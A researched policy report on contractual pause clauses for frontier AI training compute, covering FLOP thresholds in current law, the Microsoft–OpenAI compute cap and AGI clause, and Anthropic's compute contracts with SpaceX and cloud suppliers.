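# Contracts for monitoring and pausing frontier AI training compute

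## How training compute is bought, and what a pause clause must contain

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, need enormous amounts of compute, meaning the processing power used to train and run models and the chips that supply it. They rent or buy most of it from other companies, under contracts that can run for years and cost billions of dollars. A pause clause in such a contract obliges the developer to stop a training run, or lets the supplier stop it, until the developer has met stated conditions. Few contracts limit training compute at all, though an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI did, and pause clauses are still mostly proposals. A drafter would have to build one from terms that lawyers already use for other purposes, such as a supplier's right to suspend a customer's service.

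### From the chip designer to the developer

A chip designer such as Nvidia designs a processor and pays a manufacturer, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC, to make it. A compute provider buys the finished chips by the thousand, installs them in a data centre with power, cooling and fast connections between the machines, and rents out the computing capacity to AI developers. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that buy AI businesses, lists where a developer can get capacity: a hyperscaler (one of the very large cloud companies), a specialist cloud that rents out graphics processors (GPUs, the chips behind most AI training), hardware that the developer owns or leases and keeps in someone else's building, or a mixture. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, rents them out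 and trains its own Gemini models on them. Where a company trains on its own chips in its own building, there may be no supplier that could enforce a pause clause against it.

The simplest contract is a chip sale. Once the buyer has paid and ownership has passed, the seller can rely only on the conditions it wrote into the sale.

Customers rent cloud capacity on several kinds of terms. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts*, another law firm's guide, distinguishes on-demand service, reserved machines, discounts for committing to a level of use, and blocks of capacity bought in advance. On-demand service is of little use for a frontier training run, which ties thousands of chips together for weeks or months, because the provider doesn't promise that the chips will be available the next day. Even when a customer has a capacity commitment, Morgan Lewis warns, the provider may have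 promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" and may have kept the right to move resources between customers when they run short. A provider with that right already has something close to a power to stop a run, though for commercial reasons.

A developer can also lease a whole data centre, with sole use of the building and its power supply. The chips inside may belong to the developer, the landlord or a finance company. How much control a supplier has depends on what it provides. A landlord that provides only the building and electricity can cut the power but can see little of what the machines are computing, while a cloud company that runs the machines can withdraw them from individual customers.

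Large compute contracts often include take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Mayer Brown also lists minimum spending and prepayment among the usual commitments, and contrasts a contract with 18 months and $50 million remaining with one that has five years and $2 billion remaining. The larger commitment averages about $1.1 million a day. A developer that halts a training run under take-or-pay terms must keep paying unless the pause clause provides otherwise. The clause can limit the developer's loss by forbidding training but still allowing it to use the same chips to serve customers.

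These contracts already contain much of what a pause clause needs. Mayer Brown tells buyers to look for suspension rights, prohibited uses of AI, restrictions on training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the provider's access to usage data. Some contracts also restrict use of the capacity by the provider's competitors, and many require the provider's consent before the customer changes owner. Providers therefore do bargain for a say in what their customers do, but they have rarely asked for one over the size of a training run.

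### Counting the operations

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares a training run's total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed.

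A training run is the continuous or linked computation that produces one model. It begins with pre-training on a large, general body of data, followed by fine-tuning on narrower data and often by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good outputs. When the article appeared, there was no agreed standard for which of these stages to include in the compute total. Published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and all later stages. Two engineers could therefore honestly report different totals for the same model, so a contract has to define what counts.

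A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a duty applies. The main argument for using one is that models make fewer prediction errors as training compute grows along with model size and data, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Developers can also estimate compute before training, others can verify it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats the threshold as a filter for choosing which models to scrutinize more closely, because compute is only a rough guide to danger.

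Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the run keeps them at 40% of that speed, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. These are assumed round figures. Then:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. It passes 10^25 before the end of the third day, 10^26 after about 29 days and 3 × 10^26 after about 87. These times depend on the utilisation rate, and the run needs about 39 days to reach 10^26 at 30% but about 23 at 50%. A provider that knows only how many chips it has rented out, and for how long, cannot tell what the utilisation rate is, but it can calculate that this cluster needs more than eleven days to reach 10^26 even at full speed.

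### The thresholds now in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in government policy, at 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had a 10^26 threshold, but the governor vetoed it. Three later laws stand as of December 2026.

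| Law | Threshold | What counts towards it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | All training compute, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
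| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The developer (the Act calls it the "provider") must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. The second trigger matters because a run on the example cluster would reach nearly six times the threshold within two weeks of crossing it. A developer can foresee the crossing because training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources",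 according to the Commission's guidelines as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

The European threshold of 10^25 is becoming outdated. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The EU amended the Act in July, but the changes listed in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* do not affect the threshold. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to investigate developers and order corrective measures (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover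 or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The two American laws are very similar. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought it into line with California's law. Both laws cover a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that only rents out the chips is not covered. Covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety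 framework and follow it.

None of the three laws requires a developer to stop training when it reaches the compute threshold. The closest is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a registration requirement, so a developer that has filed the statement and paid its share of the costs can train a model of any size.

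### A duty by contract and a duty by law

A contract could go further and require a halt, but a contractual duty generally binds only the companies that signed, and it is generally up to them to enforce it. A statute binds everyone within its definition, whether or not they agreed to it, and a public authority enforces it. In New York, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the Act creates no right for private parties to sue. A contract is also easier to change. New York's amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and signed on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, whereas a developer and its provider could remove a pause clause in an afternoon without telling anyone. They would be most tempted to do so just before the clause was due to apply, because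 the developer wants its model and the provider wants to keep its customer happy. A serious clause therefore needs to require a third party's consent to any amendment.

### The six parts of a pause clause

A working pause clause needs a trigger, a list of the information that must be provided, a reviewer, a required action, a condition for resuming and a remedy for breach. If one is missing, the others tend to become ineffective.

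A pause clause must define its trigger precisely. "A run above 10^26 FLOP" leaves unclear whether later reinforcement learning counts, and whether the duty begins when the developer plans the run or when the total passes the threshold. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to such definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. These tests would also suit a contract, which could meet them with two compute thresholds. On the example cluster, a duty to report at 10^26 FLOP and a duty to stop at 3 × 10^26 FLOP would leave about 58 days for a review. Both thresholds would need regular revision, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same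 compute.

A contract's reporting requirements could follow a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 under President Biden's executive order on AI. The rule would have required developers to report their current and planned training, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives. A contract could also require them to report the number of chips and a running FLOP total. The provider can check some of this against its own records of machines and hours, but it has to take the test results on trust.

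Someone must then read the reports and decide whether to pause training. If nobody has to respond to a notice, the clause only requires reporting. The reviewer needs a deadline, the skill to judge test results, and access to the model itself. With only a summary from the developer's staff, the reviewer would be judging the developer's account of the model.

The clause can require the developer to delay starting, stop at the next checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), or, most severely, give up the computing capacity. Whichever the parties choose, they have to define stopping. A workable definition is that the developer makes no further updates to the model's weights, on this provider's chips or anyone else's. If the definition covered only this provider's chips, the developer could copy the checkpoint to another cloud and continue training. The move would take time because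 switching providers can require significant engineering work, as Mayer Brown notes, but a developer with several suppliers may have done most of that work already.

A pause clause needs a condition for resuming, such as a passed set of tests or the reviewer's written approval, so that the pause doesn't become a termination. It is harder to decide what should happen if the reviewer misses the deadline. Letting training resume by default rewards the developer for delay and poor paperwork, but keeping it paused lets a slow reviewer hold thousands of chips back from the work the developer rented them for. EU law offers one precedent for keeping restrictions in place during a review. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the extra duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument.

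The remedy is what happens if the developer keeps training despite a pause. Compensation is a poor fit because the provider cannot easily prove a loss and has probably been paid its full rent. The other options are suspension of service, a payment fixed in advance, or a court order to stop training, and each depends on what a court will enforce.

### Who could hold the rights

The compute provider is the obvious party to stop a training run, because it controls the machines. But it is a poor choice of reviewer, because its income depends on customers using those machines. If it also trains its own models, it has a competing motive to slow rivals down and read their test results.

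Developers also need the right to contest a finding, to keep trade secrets from a competitor, and, most importantly, to pause voluntarily without penalty. Take-or-pay terms make a voluntary pause expensive because the developer still owes minimum payments. A clause that suspended those payments or added the lost weeks to the end of the term would remove one reason to keep training, though the provider would want compensation for agreeing to it.

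A lender that has financed the chips can demand reports and require its consent to any amendment, so the parties could not quietly delete the pause clause. But a halted run may delay the revenue that repays the loan, so the lender could not be relied on to stop one. An outside evaluator, which tests models for dangerous abilities, has the most suitable skills for the review and has no chips to rent out. It would have to sign the contract or be named in it as entitled to enforce the clause, and its fee should not depend on its findings.

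Governments can hold rights by statute, as the Commission now does, or by signing a contract as a customer. They can also control access to the hardware. Mayer Brown notes that a developer with chips outside the United States may need American authorisation before it can transfer the use of them to anyone else. The most promising division of powers has the evaluator decide whether to pause a run and the provider carry out the pause. The developer can appeal quickly, and someone who gains nothing from the run can veto amendments to the contract.

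## Microsoft and OpenAI: a contract that limited training compute

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, barred Microsoft from training AI models above a certain size. This is the clearest known case of a contractual limit on training compute. Unusually, the contract let a customer limit its supplier, since Microsoft provided OpenAI's compute. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest outside investor. A separate term, the "AGI clause", would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely the point at which AI can do most human work. The companies loosened both terms in October 2025 and dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

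### The agreement of 2019

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and soon wanted more compute than a nonprofit could easily pay for. In 2017 it asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft's cloud executives balked at the cost, according to court documents that GeekWire examined. But in July 2019 Microsoft, worried about Google's lead in AI, agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its cloud computing.

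OpenAI's announcement offered Microsoft a licence only to "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the company could license any given technology but was not obliged to. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, and could then cut off Microsoft's access. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the clause's original purpose was to keep a world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

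The contract stayed private until May 2026, when it became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The Verge (2026) reported that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had used almost the same words in its charter a year before signing the contract. The report covers only this definition and mentions no safety, audit or compute terms, so it does not show whether the limit on Microsoft's training dates from 2019 or from a later deal.

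The definition is adequate as a mission statement, but it omits most of what a judge would need to know to apply it as a contractual trigger. It does not make clear whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages, whether physical work counts, or whether a system that outperforms people at ten times their cost would qualify. *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reported that some Microsoft executives objected at the time that the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, accepted it anyway because the company was so far behind in AI.

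Microsoft got some control in exchange. It could approve or block OpenAI's "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, because those needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, measured by capital contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. Over its three investments, it also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Nadella testified that the agreed future ratio is one Microsoft employee for every ten OpenAI employees.

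### A limit with no published number

The compute limit became public late, through an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business. He told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, that the OpenAI deal had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," he said. According to Jin's sources, the ban on AGI research was to run through 2030. It is unclear whether the cap had the same end date.

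Neither the article nor Microsoft's later announcements about the partnership give a figure for the cap or describe a way of checking that Microsoft kept to it. The unit is also unclear. Goldman and Kahn describe the limit as measured in FLOPS, meaning calculations per second, and then as an approximation of the cumulative computing power used in training, which is a different quantity. A cap on the rate would slow a large training run but not prevent it. If a contract held the example cluster to 10^19 FLOP per second, a quarter of its assumed speed, its owner could still reach a total of 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days instead of 29. The companies most likely agreed on a cumulative total, since the article says the cap restricted how large a model Microsoft could train, but only the contract could confirm this.

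Checking compliance would have been difficult whatever unit the limit used, because a customer cannot see a cloud company's records of its own machines. Unless the contract gave OpenAI audit rights that neither company has disclosed, OpenAI had to rely on Microsoft's word, leaks, or estimates based on the models Microsoft released. Outsiders could not easily check either, and Suleyman would not tell the reporters how many chips the team had, even after the restrictions ended.

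### The profit test of 2023

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, and the companies added a second trigger, "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft would now also lose its exclusive rights if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. This maximum was a definite sum because OpenAI's for-profit arm capped investors' returns. The Decoder, summarising a report by the technology news site The Information, puts Microsoft's maximum at $92 billion. Willison cites, at second hand, documents that give the more familiar figure of about $100 billion as the total for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft.

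Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI had to earn this money or only be able to earn it. The Decoder's earlier article *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* took the clause to require actual returns, and pointed out that OpenAI did not expect even its first annual profit until 2029. The site's later account says that the ability to earn the money was enough. An accountant can verify past profits, but a clause that requires them may not take effect until years after the technology has arrived. A test of capability can apply in time, but it relies on a forecast, and the result depends on assumptions such as the period covered. For example, a system able to earn $10 billion a year would pass a $92 billion test over ten years but fail it over five.

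Microsoft also had to approve the board's method for making this determination. This protected Microsoft from a surprise declaration, but it also allowed the company, which had the most to lose from a declaration, to delay one. The profit test made the AGI clause look more precise, but the parties could still disagree about every input to the calculation.

### The bargain of October 2025

By mid-2025 OpenAI planned to restructure its for-profit arm, partly to prepare for a stock market listing, and needed Microsoft's approval to do so. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and keep its licence beyond 2030, and The Decoder recounts that it withheld its approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that AGI was within sight. Nadella, his counterpart at Microsoft, called such talk hype and proposed 10% annual growth in world economic output as his own test. One compromise under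 discussion was to replace AGI in the contract with artificial superintelligence, which would have delayed the trigger.

They signed a new agreement in October. Its main terms, as set out by Microsoft (2025), changed both of the old restrictions:

- OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
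- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, compute thresholds would apply to the resulting models.

The announcement describes those thresholds only as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". Read literally, that phrase compares the thresholds with the size of the machines, not the number of operations in a training run, so the unit is still unclear. The phrase does show that the new limits, unlike the old cap, left Microsoft free to match the largest models then in existence.

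The panel was an improvement in principle because it took the final decision away from a party with money at stake. OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, 20% according to The Decoder, and under the October terms those payments would continue until the panel verified AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Outsiders therefore could not judge how independent it would be.

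Both sides benefited from the deal. OpenAI got its restructuring, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within ten days of the announcement, Suleyman set up a superintelligence team.

### The end of the AGI clause

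On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April they announced an amendment that made both irrelevant. Microsoft's announcement said that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. GeekWire, reporting from the Musk trial, confirmed that the companies had removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the amendment also removed the expert panel and any formal duty for OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI.

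Each side gained again, and nobody outside the two companies had a right to object. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud company, and Amazon moved quickly to offer its models. OpenAI also got a cap on the revenue share it owed Microsoft. The cap was $38 billion, according to GeekWire, which at a 20% share would correspond to $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share of its own and no longer risked losing its income because of a declaration by OpenAI's board.

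The April announcement does not mention the compute thresholds from the previous October, which were to apply until OpenAI declared AGI. Microsoft may still be bound by them, in which case the event that was supposed to end them may never come, or it may now have no compute limits at all. By June, Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, was describing Microsoft as a direct competitor to OpenAI.

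No court has interpreted the clause, so it is unclear whether the Microsoft executives who thought it unenforceable in 2019 were right. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and the jury found that he had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### The six parts of a clause, applied

Although neither restriction was a pause clause, comparing them with the six parts of one shows which parts the companies had agreed on and which were missing, at least from the public record.

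| Part | Compute cap on Microsoft | AGI clause, 2019 to October 2025 | AGI clause, October 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above an undisclosed size | AGI, or from 2023 the ability to generate a set profit | AGI |
| Information | Not public | Microsoft staff inside OpenAI; other terms not public | Not public |
| Reviewer | Not public | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies |
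| Required action | Train nothing larger | Microsoft loses access or exclusive rights | Exclusivity, revenue share and research rights end |
| Condition for resuming | None known | None known | None known |
| Remedy | Not public | The loss of rights is itself the sanction | The same |

Microsoft's experience with OpenAI is a warning about the second row, because Microsoft struggled to learn what it wanted even with contractual rights to OpenAI's know-how and staff in the building. Suleyman reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations. The Decoder adds that selective sharing made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand techniques such as "chain of thought", in which a model works through a problem in written steps. Those teams were trying to copy a technology, which is harder than confirming the size of a training run. But a reviewer who has to judge whether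 a new model is dangerous would need much the same access, from a developer with the same reasons to withhold information.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but the board was less independent of Microsoft than that suggests. After the board fired Altman in November 2023, negotiations began over who should replace its members, and Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, texted Altman their views on the candidates. In messages published by GeekWire, Nadella answered "No" to one name and Scott gave another a "Strong strong no". The board would decide when Microsoft lost its rights, and it is a poor safeguard against Microsoft if Microsoft can screen its members, though the episode doesn't prove that the new board would have favoured Microsoft.

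The two restrictions also differed in what OpenAI would have had to do to enforce them. Under the AGI clause, OpenAI could declare AGI and withhold its next model, leaving Microsoft to go to court. To enforce the compute cap, OpenAI would have had to discover an oversized training run in Microsoft's own data centres and then sue. Even with a contractual right to sue, it would have had reason to hesitate, because it depended on Microsoft's computing power for its daily operations.

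### Commercial protection or safety

The restrictions on Microsoft can arguably be read as safety measures. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, whose stated mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. If Microsoft had used OpenAI's methods to build AGI itself, the board would have had no say over the result. On this view, the cap protected the nonprofit's control over the most dangerous step, building AGI.

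The argument has some force for the AGI clause but little for the compute cap. The cap did not apply to OpenAI, which was training the larger models, and Microsoft could sell products built on those models throughout. The cap therefore kept Microsoft dependent on OpenAI for the largest models without slowing their growth. No public account connects the cap to a safety test that Microsoft could pass in order to train something bigger. The thresholds of October 2025 are even stronger evidence against the argument, since they applied only when Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property. A model of the same size that Microsoft built from its own research faced no limit, although it would have been just as dangerous. Neither company has explained publicly why it agreed to the original cap, so its purpose must be inferred, but the terms fit a company guarding its lead over a rival much better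 than one worried about large training runs.

This also helps to explain why the cap disappeared. OpenAI could trade away a commercial advantage for something it wanted more, and in 2025 Microsoft could offer its approval of the restructuring. GeekWire reports testimony that Microsoft has never rejected a request for approval from OpenAI. It did not need to, because delaying approval was enough to make OpenAI negotiate.

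### A number compared with a judgement

The AGI clause was in force for almost seven years and never took effect, though it mattered as a bargaining chip and a source of uncertainty for investors. If Suleyman's account is right, the compute cap changed Microsoft's day-to-day work. His account deserves some caution because he had an interest in explaining why Microsoft's own models had lagged, but it fits the way the two triggers worked. Microsoft's engineers could tell in advance whether a planned run would break the cap, but they could not have predicted whether the next model would outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

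A numerical trigger narrows what the parties can dispute. Suppose they disagree about whether to count the stages after pre-training, and those stages double a run's total compute. They would then dispute only runs whose pre-training uses between half the cap and the full cap, and would agree that smaller runs are allowed and larger ones are not. Disagreement about AGI had no such limits. Altman and Nadella could look at the same models and differ over whether AGI was close at all.

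A compute threshold is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Microsoft developed a family of smaller, cheaper models called Phi, and a cap on training compute does not restrict such models however useful or capable they become. A definition of AGI at least describes what people worry about. A contract could use both, with a FLOP threshold to start a review and experts to decide what follows. The Microsoft and OpenAI agreement from October 2025 contained a version of each, but the companies never connected them. The compute thresholds restricted Microsoft, the expert panel was meant to check OpenAI's declarations of AGI, and neither gave anyone the power to stop OpenAI's training.

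## Anthropic's compute contracts: a supplier's claim to take capacity back, and the cost of a delayed run

In May 2026 Elon Musk wrote in a reply on X that his company SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" it rents to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, if those models ever take "actions that harm humanity". SpaceX had just agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic. The press release about the deal did not mention such a right, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract included one. No document published since then has confirmed that it does.

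If the contract contains the term, it has the safety purpose that the limits on Microsoft lacked. But Musk's wording includes only two of the six parts of a pause clause, a trigger and an action. He did not say who would decide that harm had occurred, what Anthropic would have to report, or how it could get the chips back. The trigger is also so vague that a court might struggle to apply it. It concerns what an AI does, so it would normally take effect only once a model was in use, and a training run of any size could finish without setting it off.

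Musk would be an awkward person to hold this right. In February he accused Anthropic's AI of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. By May he was praising the company's leaders. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, because it has absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok model. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and attributed the other 20% to Musk's habit of changing his mind.

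### The terms the companies filed

SpaceX published its own account on 20 May in the prospectus for its stock market listing, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026). Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total payments over the full term at nearly $45 billion.

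Eight days later Musk wrote on X that the agreement was shorter, "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter", and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, he explained that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* pointed out that SpaceX had not disclosed the 180-day term in its prospectus.

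The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic could have had a guaranteed 180 days, after which either side could end the contract, which would run until 2029 at the latest. If the 180 days ran from the announcement on 6 May, SpaceX could have given notice on 2 November and had its chips back on 31 January 2027.

The companies then kept enlarging the deal. On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its own listing. According to the filing, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic had agreed to spend "up to $120.5 billion" over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That monthly rent is about two and a half times the figure in May and roughly twice what Anthropic spent on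 all its compute in an average month of the first half of 2026.

The new terms also pushed back the earliest exit. IBTimes UK reports that neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, and that cancelling after that requires 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the agreements could therefore end in late April and late June 2027 at the earliest. Anthropic left these terms unchanged when it amended the prospectus on 10 November.

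The next day, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X. According to the summary, the SpaceX arrangement would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Infobae reported no known cancellation notice from either company.

### Leaving without giving a reason

A right to leave on 90 days' notice is a no-fault exit, meaning the party using it doesn't have to show that the other did anything wrong. Once the initial periods are over, SpaceX could do most of what Musk claimed in May just by giving notice, without proving harm, identifying a dangerous model or persuading a judge. The exit also gives SpaceX bargaining power. It could offer to stay on condition that an outside evaluator reviewed Anthropic's next large run before it started.

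SpaceX could use the same right to back any other demand, such as a higher rent. It disclosed in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, a second site where it rents capacity to Anthropic. If SpaceX took those chips back and used them for Grok, it would slow Anthropic's training and speed up a competitor's. That would be a commercial decision even if Musk described it as a safety measure. Anthropic could not challenge his motives, because a no-fault exit doesn't depend on them.

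A 90-day notice period is also too long to stop a training run in time. The example cluster of 100,000 chips passes 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days. In 90 days it performs about 3.1 × 10^26, which exceeds even the higher threshold suggested earlier for a duty to stop. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips. If they were as fast as the chips in the example and all worked on one model, they would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. A developer that received notice on the first day of a run could finish it, copy the weights elsewhere and still have weeks of service left. It would also have a reason to hurry. The delay is currently even longer than 90 days. If SpaceX became alarmed in early December 2026, it could not lawfully use the exit to recover any capacity until late April.

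The exit is also blunt, because it ends the service for everything Anthropic does with the chips, including safety research, and sets no condition for getting them back. It may not affect the training run that worries the supplier. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic announced the first SpaceX deal as a way to serve paying Claude subscribers and immediately doubled some usage limits. If Anthropic trained its next model on Amazon's or Google's chips, losing Colossus would hurt subscribers first. The loss would still put some pressure on training, because Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus, and could move chips from research to customers.

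Using the exit would be expensive for SpaceX too. IBTimes UK reports that 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue came from an unnamed "Customer B", which a Bloomberg source identified as Anthropic. Grok had too few users to fill Colossus 1 when SpaceX rented it out, and the analyst Antoine Chkaiban told Roytburg that Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of chips standing idle. SpaceX can most easily afford to take the capacity back when compute is scarce, because Grok or another tenant would then want it. Musk himself named scarcity as a reason he might need it, and scarcity has nothing to do with how dangerous Anthropic's models are.

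### What the other suppliers can end

Anthropic's other large contracts are much harder to leave. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September, and CNA published Reuters' account of the terms in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The SpaceX figures below come from the public version.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How the commitment can end or shrink |
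|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic owes the minimum whatever it uses |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes the minimum whatever it uses |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a material breach and does not cure it |
| Broadcom-related equipment leases | About $161.2 billion | Only if one party defaults |
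| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, after January and March 2027 |

The SpaceX figure is a maximum, while the Amazon and Google figures are minimums. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic told investors, and it has similar terms with Amazon. Infobae, citing the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, describes the contracts with all three cloud companies as mostly non-cancellable except for an uncured material breach, which is a serious failure to perform that the party at fault doesn't fix in the time allowed.

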